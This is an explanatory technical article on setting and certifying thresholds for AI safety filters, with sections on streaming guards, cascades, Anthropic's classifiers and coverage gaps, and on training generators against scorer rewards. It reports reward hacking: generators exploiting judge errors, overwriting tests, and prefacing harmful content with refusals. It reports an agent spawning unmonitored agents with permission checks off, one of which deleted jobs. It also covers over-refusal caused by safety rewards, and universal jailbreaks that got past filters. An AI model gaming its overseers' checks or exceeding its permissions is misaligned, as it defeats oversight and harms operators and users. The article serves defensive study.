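| Limit | Naive | Empirical | Learn Then Test | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 67.6% | 82.6% | 0.0% | 21.3% |
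| 10% | 57.9% | 60.0% | 5.0% | 42.6% |
| 15% | 56.1% | 62.5% | 4.2% | 51.1% |
| 20% | 46.5% | 55.9% | 10.3% | 61.7% |
| 40% | 27.7% | 45.5% | 11.8% | 72.3% |
| 50% | 8.5% | 26.1% | 8.3% | 76.6% |
| All | 42.0% | 51.7% | 7.8% | 54.3% |

The empirical rule broke the limit more often than the naive one, but by much less. It exceeded the limit by 1.2 percentage points on average, counting settings within the limit as zero, compared with 7.1 points for the naive rule. In the worst case, 78% of the inputs that the naive rule let through were harmful, when the limit was 5%.

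The 7.8% for Learn Then Test is only a rough check of its guarantee. The test sets have between 250 and 1,050 examples, so an observed rate can exceed the limit by chance even when the true rate doesn't. Messoudi and Mansar also split each data set only once. Brom and Weigang drew thousands of labelled samples for each of 190 evaluations, in which models had to reach a required accuracy on the cases they decided alone. Thresholds based on the observed accuracy fell short of that accuracy in 147 of the evaluations, while thresholds from Learn Then Test met it in all of them.

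Calibration varied so much between data sets that the naive rule could either allow too much risk or be stricter than necessary. Jev's maker trained it to give calibrated probabilities, but its expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.034 to 0.290.

| Data set | What the scorer judges | Jev's ECE |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | harmful prompts | 0.034 |
| ATBench | records of agents' actions | 0.076 |
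| StackOverflow | relevance of search results | 0.099 |
| Aegis | harmful prompts | 0.183 |
| S-Labs | prompt injections | 0.185 |
| SciDocs | relevance of search results | 0.290 |

With a 15% limit on the false omission rate, Jev's naive threshold gave a rate of 20.8% on Aegis. On WildGuardMix the rate was 3.3%, but the filter blocked almost a third of the harmless prompts. Learn Then Test gave a looser threshold on WildGuardMix, which blocked 3% of the harmless prompts and had a false omission rate of 12.8%.

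Qwen3Guard is the clearest example of a scorer that ranks well but has unusable probabilities. On the prompt injections, its AUROC was 0.968 and its ECE was 0.474. The naive threshold for a 15% limit on the false omission rate let through every harmless input and nearly every attack, which gave a rate of 47.8%. The Learn Then Test threshold, applied to the same scores, lowered the rate to 13.5% and still let through 93% of the harmless inputs.

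Most of these results are indirect evidence about scoring outputs, because the two moderation sets label users' prompts, not a generator's responses. Only ATBench covers what an AI system did. On ATBench, only one of the seven scorers, a simple classifier trained on 500 labelled records, had a threshold certified at the 5% limit. At that threshold, it blocked about 60% of the harmless records.

When Learn Then Test certifies no threshold, the sample may be too small or the scorer too weak. More labels help only with the first problem. Messoudi and Mansar strengthened one scorer, the small open model Kev-0.8B, by fine-tuning it for 37 minutes on about 10,000 examples, mostly from the same sources as the test data. The number of settings with a certified threshold rose from 13 to 31 out of 36.

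### When traffic differs from the sample

The guarantee holds only if the labelled sample and the later traffic come from the same distribution. Brom and Weigang tested Jev on data where the two differed, using the task of working out what users want from a voice assistant. They used English requests to choose a threshold meant to give 95% accuracy on the cases Jev decided alone. The threshold reached that accuracy in only 8 of 51 other languages and regional variants. Guarantees based on clean text also failed when the text contained ordinary typing errors. Even on newly collected requests, the Learn Then Test guarantee failed in two of six cases.

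An operator should therefore draw the sample from the product's own recent traffic and repeat the procedure regularly. Brom and Weigang found that when the data changed in ways that made a model worse, choosing the threshold again in every time window met the risk limit most often. A guarantee based on last month's traffic also doesn't cover an attack that spread this week.

### When harm is rare

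The data sets in Messoudi and Mansar's study are between 44% and 67% positive, whereas a deployed generator may produce one harmful output in a thousand. This changes what a limit on the false omission rate means. If π is the base rate, then

false omission rate = π(1 − recall) / [π(1 − recall) + (1 − π)(1 − false positive rate)]

Take a scorer with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

| Base rate | False omission rate with the scorer | If everything is allowed |
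|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.2% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The scorer exceeds a 5% limit in the first case. In the second, the risk would be one-fiftieth of the limit even with the filter off. A threshold certified on balanced data would probably also meet the limit in real traffic, but it might block a large share of harmless outputs when the limit doesn't require it. On Aegis, the threshold that Learn Then Test chose for Jev at the 15% limit blocked a third of the harmless prompts.

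A much lower limit would be meaningful again but very hard to test. To certify a false omission rate of 0.01%, the operator needs at least 23,025 allowed outputs, none of them harmful. One annotator spending a minute on each would take 384 hours to label them. If the annotator wrongly marked even 1% of the harmless outputs as harmful, the errors would add about 230 false cases, and no threshold could pass.

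Limiting the miss rate, the share of harmful outputs that the scorer allows, is usually more practical. The miss rate doesn't depend on the base rate, provided that the kinds of harm stay the same. Learn Then Test works as before, except that N is now the number of harmful examples in the sample and K is the number of those that the threshold allows. With 200 harmful examples, a 10% limit on the miss rate and a δ of 10%, a threshold passes if it allows at most 14 of them.

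The hard part is finding 200 harmful examples that represent the harm in real traffic. As with fitting a temperature, the sample has to include low-scoring outputs, or the certified miss rate will be far too low. User reports and expert testers can supply some of these cases. If the operator samples cases at different rates and weights them to compensate, the simple binomial test no longer applies.

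The share of outputs that are harmful and reach the public is the base rate times the miss rate. If at most 0.1% of outputs are harmful and the scorer misses at most 5% of them, at most 50 harmful outputs reach users per million generated. The operator can establish the two limits separately. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong, both hold with a probability of at least 90%.

A limit on misses does not limit false positives, since blocking every output would meet it. The operator should take the highest certified threshold and measure its false positive rate on ordinary traffic. If that rate is too high for the product, no certified threshold for this scorer is acceptable, and the operator needs a better scorer or more labels.

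A scorer may also meet an overall limit while missing most of the harm in one category. If the operator sets a separate 5% limit on misses for each of ten categories, it can divide the 10% error level by ten. Each category then needs at least 90 harmful examples instead of 45, even if the scorer misses none of them. Few operators will have that many examples of rare and very serious harms.

If an operator only counts misses, a missed rude reply counts as much as a missed working weapon recipe. Angelopoulos and colleagues also provide a test for losses between 0 and 1, so an operator with severity labels could count a missed output rated 80 out of 100 as a loss of 0.8 and limit the average loss. This requires an agreed severity scale, and many trivial cases can keep the average low despite a few disastrous ones. A separate limit for the top severity band would be safer.

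### MultiRisk and several limits at once

Some systems run several scorers on each output and respond differently to each. Learn Then Test can set their thresholds by testing combinations. A combination passes only if it meets every limit, so the operator uses the largest of its p-values. But with two scores and 100 candidate thresholds for each, there are 10,000 combinations and no obvious order for testing them.

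Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, avoid this search by putting the filters in order of priority. The first score above its threshold decides what happens to the output, and the later filters don't act on it. Each filter has a budget, which limits the average cost of its response. In their example, a high unsafety score makes the system refuse to answer, and a score for lack of variety makes it generate a new response. If the responses have costs C₁ and C₂, the budgets are β₁ and β₂, and the thresholds are λ₁ and λ₂, the limits are

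C₁ · P(S₁ > λ₁) ≤ β₁

C₂ · P(S₁ ≤ λ₁ and S₂ > λ₂) ≤ β₂

Lowering a threshold makes its filter respond more often. The method therefore sets each threshold in turn as low as its budget permits, so it doesn't need to search over combinations of thresholds.

Suppose the bank will refuse at most 2% of replies and add a warning to at most another 5%. Each refusal or warning counts as 1 toward its limit, and the bank has scores for 1,000 past replies. MultiRisk counts one extra, unseen reply as if it had triggered the filter, so the number of refusals plus one, divided by 1,001, must be at most 0.02. The bank can therefore set the first threshold to refuse up to 19 of the 1,000 replies, and the second to add a warning to up to 49 of the remaining 981. When some outputs count more than others, the method also tightens the earlier limits slightly while it calculates the later thresholds.

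Joshi and colleagues prove that the average cost of each response stays within its budget if the past and future outputs are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Under further conditions, the unused part of each budget shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of past outputs. In a simpler version without the extra reply, costs can exceed the budgets by any amount.

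The guarantee is weaker than Learn Then Test's because it holds only on average over possible samples. The bank might refuse 1.7% of replies with one sample and 2.3% with another. Learn Then Test would keep the true rate within the limit for at least 90% of samples.

The budgets cap how often the system refuses or adds a warning, not how much harm gets through. In the bank's case, the method doesn't require information about which replies were harmful, and it would meet its budget even if all 19 refusals were mistakes. Harm can be counted in the penalty for returning an answer unchanged, which MultiRisk is designed to minimize within the budgets but doesn't cap.

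Joshi and colleagues tested MultiRisk on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of answers to sensitive questions. They aimed to maximize helpfulness under two safety constraints and one uncertainty constraint, using scores from a judge model and a filter that measures how improbable a text is. MultiRisk kept each constrained quantity close to its target and did better on the overall objective than the methods they compared it with.

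MultiRisk suits an operator limited mainly by review capacity, such as one whose team can review 1,000 outputs a day. An operator that has promised to limit harm can instead certify a miss rate with Learn Then Test and then check whether its team can review all the resulting flags. If the team can't, the operator has to hire more reviewers, improve the scorer or accept a higher miss rate.

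## Filtering outputs as they are generated

A filter has to act on each output while the user waits. It can allow the output, add a warning, have the generator write a new output, route the request to a safer model, block the output, or hold it until a person has read it.

### Matching actions to scores

The table shows how the bank might assign these actions in its live chat. The score is a calibrated probability that a reply contains forbidden investment advice. Based on the bank's costs, the limit for sending a reply is 4.8%, or 2.5% if staff can review replies first.

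| Score | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Allow |
| 0.01 to 0.048 | Allow, with a note that the reply is general information |
| 0.048 to 0.30 | Regenerate once, with the relevant rule added to the instructions, and score the new reply |
| 0.30 to 0.70 | Route the question to a safer model that answers only from text the bank has approved |
| 0.70 and above | Block, and offer a call with an adviser |

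Email customers can wait an hour, so there the bank holds every reply that scores 0.025 or more for a person to read.

If the chatbot's reply about index funds scores 0.62, the customer gets the safer model's explanation of how savings accounts and index funds differ. A score that high often means that the customer asked for advice, and the same generator would probably give it again. These ranges suit violations that cost tens of pounds. For instructions to make a weapon, a warning to the user would be pointless, and the operator would block at a low score. (A warning can also go to the generator, as GuardAdvisor's do.)

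Regenerating rejected replies raises the chance that a harmful one reaches the user, because the scorer may miss the harm in a new draft. Suppose the generator writes a harmful reply every time and the scorer misses 10% of them, independently. With one redraft, the chance that a harmful reply reaches the user rises from 10% to 19%, and with five redrafts to 47%. The bank therefore allows one redraft and routes the question to the safer model if the scorer rejects that too.

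### Scoring a finished reply or a partial one

A scorer that runs after the reply is finished can check the full text, but the user has to wait for it. A streaming scorer checks the text as the generator writes it, so the user can start reading early and the filter can stop the reply partway. Suppose a generator writes 50 tokens per second, a reply has 500 tokens, and one pass of a guard model takes 0.2 seconds. The last column assumes that each check wrongly flags harmless text 0.1% of the time, independently of the other checks.

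| When the filter checks | Wait before text appears | Checks per reply | Harmless replies stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the last token | 10.2 seconds | 1 | 0.1% |
| After every 25 tokens | 0.7 seconds | 20 | 2.0% |
| After every token, with a scorer built for this | under 0.1 seconds | 500 | 39% |

Repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm, because a single flag stops the reply. *NExT-Guard* (2026) likewise counts a response as unsafe if a streaming guard triggers at any point. With n independent checks that each have a false positive rate f, the filter stops a harmless reply with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Real checks are not independent, since an alarming phrase is still in the text at the next check, so the increase is usually smaller than in the table. An operator can measure the false positive rate for whole replies by recording the highest score that each harmless reply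 reaches, and can then use those scores to choose the threshold.

*FreoStream* (2026) points out that partial text can mislead a scorer in both directions. A reply with a suspicious opening may turn out to be harmless, and a harmful reply may look harmless until late. For example, "Some people pour bleach on top of an acid drain cleaner" could lead to a warning about chlorine gas or to a recommendation. If the filter stops the reply there, the user may miss the warning.

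*Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which predicts how harmful a response's likely continuations are instead of waiting for a violation. It missed fewer unsafe responses, and stopped more of them in time, than a comparable guard trained to find where the harm begins. But a guard that acts on a forecast stops text that is still harmless. Operators should test such a guard on harmless replies with alarming openings, where its forecast is most likely to be wrong.

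### How quickly streaming guards react

Stream Qwen3Guard labels every token as safe, controversial or unsafe as it arrives. To train it, the Qwen Team located where the harm began in each harmful response. They cut the response off after each token, had several models continue it, and marked the token as suspect if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. Models sometimes write harmful continuations of harmless text, so a judge model also assessed the partial text alone. The team treated the first token that failed both tests as the start of the harm and gave all later tokens the same label.

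To reduce false alarms, the guard flags a response only when two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows a modest loss from streaming. In strict mode, the 8-billion-parameter streaming version averages an F1 of 80.9 on seven sets of English responses, compared with 83.6 for the version that reads finished responses. The largest drops are about 6 points on SafeRLHF and about 5 on XSTest. The two versions also produce their labels differently, so reading partial text may not explain the whole loss.

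The guard usually flags unsafe text soon after it appears. In about 86% of 813 responses, its first flag fell within the sentence that annotators had marked as the first unsafe one. On 569 samples that also included the generator's reasoning, it detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens about 67% of the time. At 50 tokens per second, 128 tokens take 2.6 seconds to generate, so a user watching the text appear may read some of the harmful part. The filter can prevent this by holding back the latest text, but a buffer of 40 tokens would delay the reply by 0.8 seconds.

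An ordinary guard model can also check partial text, but it may have to reread the whole response each time. In the Qwen Team's comparison, which checked every 32 tokens, the time this took grew much faster with response length than Stream Qwen3Guard's did.

ResponseGuard is fast enough to check an answer after every sentence because it gives a label without reasoning first. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), it stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text. The median stop came 7% of the way into the answer. These results depend on a threshold chosen for early stopping, so they don't show how many harmful answers the guard would stop at a false positive rate of 1%.

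When the guard flags a response, the filter can delete the last few words and have the generator try again. The Qwen Team tested this with CARE, a framework that holds the latest 40 tokens, discards them if the guard raises a flag, and prompts the generator to reconsider before it continues, up to five times. The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, and about nine in ten were harmful. With reasoning mode off, Qwen3-4B's share of safe responses rose from 47.5% to 85.7% according to one judge model, and from 64.7% to 95.7% according to WildGuard. This added an average wait of 70 tokens, or 1.4 seconds at 50 tokens per second. The quality score rose from 50.0 to 66.4, but the same model judged both quality and safety and may have scored safe answers higher because they were safe.

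### Cascades

Running a large model on every output is too expensive for many products. In a cascade, a scorer that uses little compute checks every output and sends only the suspicious ones to a large model. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to work from 2001 on finding objects in images, in which a simple test quickly rejected most of the negative examples. Companies also use cascades for text that people write. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes how DoorDash has fast models settle the obvious cases in its marketplace chat and a language model score the rest.

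If the cheap scorer costs c₁ per output, the costly one costs c₂, and the cheap scorer escalates a share e of all outputs, then

average cost = c₁ + e · c₂

overall recall = r₁ · r₂

where r₁ is the share of harmful outputs that the cheap scorer escalates and r₂ is the share of those that the costly scorer flags.

In this example, 1,000 of a million outputs are harmful. The second scorer uses 100 times as much compute per output as the first, and it flags 90% of the harmful outputs it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. The table compares three thresholds for the first scorer.

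| Cheap scorer escalates | Harm missed by the cheap scorer | Harm missed by the costly scorer | Overall recall | False alarms | Cost, relative to the costly scorer on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of harmful, 1% of harmless | 200 | 80 | 72.0% | 200 | 2.1% |
| 95% of harmful, 5% of harmless | 50 | 95 | 85.5% | 999 | 6.1% |
| 99% of harmful, 10% of harmless | 10 | 99 | 89.1% | 1,998 | 11.1% |

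If the first scorer passes a harmful output, the second scorer never sees it. Under the strictest escalation rule (top row), 200 harmful outputs would go undetected even if the second scorer were perfect. The operator should therefore set a low threshold for escalation and rely on the second scorer to clear the false alarms. The operator should also measure r₂ on escalated outputs, because the harmful ones among them may be easier or harder to judge than harmful outputs in general.

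Some cascades escalate only the outputs that the first scorer classifies with low confidence. ResponseGuard's error rate was 17.2% on all cases and 5.5% on those left after it had referred the least confident half. In 1,000 cases, about 28 of its 172 errors would be among the 500 it kept. A better delegate judge couldn't correct those errors because it would never receive them, and any harmful outputs among them would be ones that ResponseGuard had confidently classified as safe. Referring half of all traffic would also be impractical for most products.

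### Constitutional Classifiers and their successor

Anthropic uses filters to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The original system, *Constitutional Classifiers*, scored prompts and streamed responses separately. Anthropic trained it on synthetic examples based on a written safety policy, called a "constitution". On 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations, the system raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, which is about 19 more refusals. It also increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

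Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes two rounds of testing early versions of the filter for universal jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that get past the safeguards on most questions in a field. In the first round, 405 invited testers spent over 3,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak that drew out answers about as detailed as an unprotected model's. In a later public challenge, 339 people got past the filter on the first of eight questions, but only four got answers to all eight, each after an estimated 33 hours or more. Anthropic warns that its production classifiers may be easier to beat than the tested versions because they are smaller and have a lower target for false positives.

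The 2026 successor is a cascade. A linear probe reads the generator's activations during every exchange and escalates suspicious ones to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score of an escalated exchange combines the two raw scores:

z = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe outputs 3 and the classifier outputs −1, the combined score is 1.2, so strong evidence of risk from the probe can outweigh weak evidence of safety from the classifier.

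Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three others, including their own version of the older design. The table shows the compute used relative to that version.

| System | Relative computing cost | Refusals on real traffic | Serious attacks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate prompt and response classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
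| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade of probe and language model | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The cost formula shows why the cascade with a probe costs less than the cascade of two language models. In the latter, the smaller model costs about a third as much as the larger and escalates about 10% of traffic. The average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the larger model's, and the smaller model accounts for 77% of it. The probe costs almost nothing and escalates 5.5% of traffic, so the average cost is about 0.055 of the larger model's, roughly an eighth of the two-model cascade's.

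The evidence that the new system refuses less often is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues compare its refusal rate of 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but their own version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, and the other two systems refused less than the new one. The 0.05% comes from a month in which the new system scored Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic without blocking anything. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the exchanges that the probe escalated were then flagged.

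The attack counts are again too small to show that the new system is harder to beat. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce at most one serious attack about 12% of the time. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak. However, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade of two language models, using automated tools and substantial effort. The safest conclusion is that Anthropic greatly reduced the compute its filter needs without making it noticeably weaker.

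Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to have contributed to the savings in compute, which came from the cascade and from reusing activations that the generator had already produced. Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe with a supervised loss and fine-tuned the language model on labelled synthetic exchanges.

### Outputs that the filter never scores

These measurements include only outputs that went through the filter. If the filter covers a share k of the traffic, and harmful outputs are equally common in the rest, the filter's overall recall is k times the measured recall. A filter with 95% recall that covers 90% of traffic would then stop 85.5% of harmful outputs. The true figure may be lower, because people who want harmful outputs have a reason to look for the uncovered 10%.

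Anthropic deliberately exempts certain users from its real-time classifiers if their work requires it, after manually checking each organisation's legitimacy and security practices. Other gaps in coverage are accidental, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, disclosed a very large one.

According to The Next Web, Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025. Until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, generated about 133 million exchanges there. Outside vendors vetted these people, in many cases without screening that could stop even the less capable threat actors Anthropic worries about. The company acknowledged that such a person could probably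 have got a job at one of the vendors.

The internal setting responsible had also switched off the logging, so reviewers received no flags from these platforms for eleven months. The later review of the stored transcripts found no concerning misuse, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Webull reports that Anthropic has fixed the fault but is concerned that similar gaps could exist elsewhere. Anthropic also revised its February rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that undiscovered gaps are the main worry, and adds that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a way around them.

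The same *Risk Report* describes a smaller gap in the monitoring of Anthropic's own agents. As rud.is recounts, an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Outdated instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and the monitoring did not cover these agents either. One of them deleted a large number of jobs, which is how Anthropic learned of the problem.

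A better scorer would not have prevented either incident. Tests of a scorer's accuracy can't reveal this kind of fault, so an operator has to test the route that outputs take. The operator can choose a harmless phrase that the filter should always block, regularly send it through every app, vendor platform and internal tool, and check that the filter blocks and logs it. It can also compare the number of outputs with the number of scores. If the generator wrote 1,000,000 outputs and the filter recorded 990,000 scores, 10,000 outputs went out unchecked. This count has to run in a separate system so that a flag that disables the filter can't also disable the count. Exemptions should also expire unless someone renews them.

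Time-outs can create the same kind of gap. If the scorer doesn't return a score in time, the filter has to either release the output or withhold it. Releasing it keeps the product running during a fault but leaves the output unchecked. Long outputs will be the most affected because they take longest to score. The bank could release unscored replies about opening hours and withhold those about savings, using a simple keyword rule that works even when the scorer is down.

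## Using the score to train the generator

Filtering outputs by risk score leaves the generator unchanged, so it keeps producing the same kinds of harmful output. Training the generator with a reward for low risk scores changes what it produces, but this rewards both safe outputs and harmful ones that the scorer wrongly rates as low risk.

Suppose a generator gives 1,000 harmful answers to 10,000 dangerous requests, and the scorer catches 900 of them. If training eliminates those 900 but not the other 100, harmful answers fall by 90%, but the scorer catches none of those that remain. If training also makes answers like those 100 more common, the average score can keep improving while that kind of harm grows. On a fixed test set, the scorer's recall stays at 90% in both cases, because the test set still contains the old mix of answers. A filter or audit that uses the same scorer also misses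 the remaining harmful answers, because it gives them the same low scores.

### How training finds the scorer's mistakes

Maths problems show this clearly, because a program can check the answers. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small generators with GRPO, using a judge model's assessment of each solution as the only reward. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of a generator's solutions the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. With a more accurate 7-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose only from 47% to 58% and accuracy stayed at 33%. One solution the larger judge accepted was right in every step except the final sum.

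A fixed test measures how often a scorer passes each kind of bad output, but not how often the generator would write it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiply the two rates in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* to predict which of the scorer's weaknesses a generator will exploit first. Suppose the generator writes 256 answers per training step. One style of harmful answer makes up 2% of them, and the scorer passes 20% of that style. Another style makes up only 0.01%, but the scorer passes 90% of it. The common style earns an undeserved reward about once per step and the rare one about once every 43 steps, so training reinforces the common style first. A test set with equal numbers of each would rank the rare style as the bigger weakness, because the scorer passes it more often.

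Lyu and colleagues tested this on maths judges, after adding known flaws to the generator's fine-tuning data so that it would produce them often enough. The generator exploited a flaw in 12 of the main runs. The first flaw it exploited had the highest product in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

The pattern of a scorer's errors can matter more than their number. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a generator on coding tasks where it could cheat by overwriting the tests, and penalised it whenever a monitor detected cheating. Simulated monitors with 70% accuracy and random errors worked at least as well as real monitors that were equally or more accurate. A generator can't learn to exploit random errors. One of the real monitors, a judge, tended to miss cheating that came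 with an explanation. When this judge's verdicts set the penalties, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%.

### Validating Jev as a reward

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for safety scores. They used the decision model Jev to estimate the probability p that a response is harmful, and gave the generator a reward of 1 − p on harmful prompts. On other prompts, they rewarded it for not refusing. They also considered a cascade in which Jev's confidence, the larger of p and 1 − p, determines whether a response goes to a delegate judge.

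Their validation procedure has four stages:

1. Before training, fix the wording of the questions and choose the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 95% of the confident verdicts on 100 labelled responses are correct.
2. Score a larger set of human-labelled responses to see whether the confident errors are misses or false alarms, and whether other guard models make the same errors.
3. Train the generator, and use separate reference judges to measure how much harm the scorer confidently passes. A statistically significant fall counts as a pass. A significant rise counts as escape, meaning that the generator has moved more harm to where the scorer can't see it, and the developer needs a different scorer or reward. If neither change is significant, the fourth stage decides.
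4. Have people label responses from the end of training, including ones that the scorer confidently passed.

The first stage gave a threshold of 0.93, so a response goes to the delegate judge when Jev's probability of harm is between 0.07 and 0.93. A harmful response that scores below 0.07 is a confident miss.

In the second stage, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses and raised no confident false alarms, so all its confident errors on this set were of the kind a generator could exploit. Lee and colleagues compared it with two guard models, setting their thresholds so that all three referred 19.4% of responses to a delegate. Llama Guard 3 confidently missed 29 harmful responses, including 15 of Jev's 30, and WildGuard missed 33, including 16 of Jev's. If the errors were independent, one would expect only three or four shared misses with each model. Raising Jev's threshold to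 0.99 would have cut its confident misses to 1.9% of harmful responses, but the delegate would have had to judge 63% of all responses.

Models share confident errors on other tasks too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Jev and several language models grade answers against written criteria. The language models repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same companies also repeated them. Some of this overlap may come from wrong human labels, since models that all disagree with a wrong label are counted as sharing an error.

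### When the share rises but the amount falls

In the third stage, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for 300 steps on a pool of 12,000 prompts, 40% of them harmful. Qwen3Guard served as the main reference judge and gpt-oss-120b as the second, and neither contributed to the reward. The study tracks two measures:

share = confident misses / all harmful responses

amount = confident misses / all responses to harmful prompts

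The table converts the results of two Llama runs to counts per 10,000 responses to harmful prompts. In the second run, the reward was 1 if Jev's probability of harm was below 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| Reward and period | Harmful responses | Confident misses | Share | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, first 50 steps | 1,030 | 148 | 14.3% | 1.48% |
| Probability, second half of training | 300 | 54 | 18.1% | 0.54% |
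| 0 or 1, first 50 steps | 1,710 | 241 | 14.1% | 2.41% |
| 0 or 1, second half of training | 1,650 | 393 | 23.9% | 3.93% |

With the probability reward, confident misses fell by 64% and the rest of the harm fell by 72%, so confident misses made up a larger share of the remaining harm. With the reward of 0 or 1, their share rose because there were more of them, while the total amount of harm hardly changed. Judged by the share alone, both runs would look like failures.

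According to Qwen3Guard, the amount fell in all 11 runs that used Jev's probability as the reward. The fall was significant in seven runs, and the other four needed the human audit. According to the second reference judge, the amount fell in 10 of the 11. With the reward of 0 or 1, it rose significantly in both Llama runs, by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points, which meets the criterion for escape.

The difference may be partly because the probability still distinguishes between responses that all pass. Suppose seven of eight responses are refusals that score 0.01 and the eighth is a harmful answer that scores 0.05. With the reward of 0 or 1, all eight get a 1, so they give GRPO no training signal. With the probability reward, the refusals get 0.99 and the harmful answer gets 0.95. After GRPO's rescaling, this small gap gives the harmful answer an advantage of −2.65. On Llama, all eight rewards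 were equal in 92% of harmful-prompt groups with the reward of 0 or 1, and in 70–75% with the probability reward.

This explains why the reward of 0 or 1 puts less pressure on confident misses, but not why they became more common. Lee and colleagues also used 0-or-1 verdicts from another judge, gpt-4o-mini. Confident misses then became more common with Llama and less common with Qwen. Neither change was statistically significant, but the effect may depend on the generator.

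The result also depends on the scorer. When Lee and colleagues replaced Jev with WildGuard's probability, the share of responses that Qwen3Guard labelled unsafe barely changed. The share that the second reference judge labelled unsafe rose in both runs, and the rise was significant in one, from 0.95% to 2.01%. Most of the responses behind this rise began with a refusal and then supplied the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so Lee and colleagues would have missed the rise if Qwen3Guard had been their only reference judge.

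### Safety and helpfulness after training

The reward that failed the third stage would have passed if it had been tested only on safety benchmarks. The table gives the results of both runs for each reward. The first column shows how often HarmBench's 300 harmful requests succeeded, and the second shows how often the trained generator refused harmless prompts from OR-Bench-Hard. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the trained generator's answers to the original generator's on ordinary instructions.

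| Generator and reward | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7% | 28.7% | – |
| Llama, probability | 4.0%, 15.3% | 25.6%, 15.7% | 22.7%, 34.1% |
| Llama, 0 or 1 | 16.3%, 16.7% | 9.0%, 24.0% | 27.5%, 33.9% |
| Llama, probability and helpfulness | 1.7%, 3.3% | 42.8%, 22.9% | 59.4%, 53.2% |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0% | 17.9% | – |
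| Qwen, probability | 5.3%, 4.7% | 47.8%, 76.9% | 16.8%, 19.7% |
| Qwen, probability and helpfulness | 2.7%, 11.7% | 70.2%, 26.6% | 44.1%, 46.5% |

The safety reward made ordinary answers much worse. On Llama, their average length fell from 444 tokens to 183 in one run and 283 in the other. The reward on harmless prompts only discouraged refusals, so it did not encourage full answers. Adding Jev's rating of helpfulness to this reward solved the problem on Llama and reduced it on Qwen, but most of the resulting generators still refused more harmless prompts than before training.

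Refusing everything is the simplest way for a generator to get a high safety score. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a generator rewarded only for the guard model's safety score became almost perfectly safe by refusing an extremely large share of requests. A combined reward that also penalised excessive refusal raised the generator's safety rate from about 60% to over 97%, as measured by WildGuard. Using WildGuard is better than having Qwen3Guard grade a generator trained on its own scores, but the two guard models may share errors.

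The results also differed between the two runs with each reward and changed during training. In one Llama run that used gpt-4o-mini's verdicts as the reward, attacks succeeded 73% of the time at step 100 and 7.7% at step 300. A developer should therefore test several saved versions of the generator and not assume that the last one is typical.

### What people found in the confident passes

For the fourth stage, two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. These included 60 responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged as unsafe or controversial. Under the final human labels, only 13.3% of these 60 were harmful. Lee and colleagues estimate that the reference judges overstate the level of confident misses seven- to ninefold. The measured fall in confident misses during training is still informative if the judges overstated them to a similar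 degree at the start, but the audit didn't cover earlier responses.

Across the audit, Jev confidently passed 10 responses that the final labels marked as harmful. When Lee and colleagues gave all 200 responses to the delegate judge, gpt-4o-mini, it caught none of the 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. In a real cascade, Jev wouldn't have referred any of the 10 to these models.

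Ten responses are too few to show that a delegate judge is useless. A judge that catches a quarter of such cases has about a 6% chance of catching none in ten. The labels are also uncertain, because the two annotators never both marked a confident miss as harmful. Many of these responses may be borderline, which would make the shared errors less serious. gpt-4o-mini did much better on the nine harmful responses that Jev was unsure about, catching seven, but it also flagged 58% of the harmless responses that Jev was unsure about.

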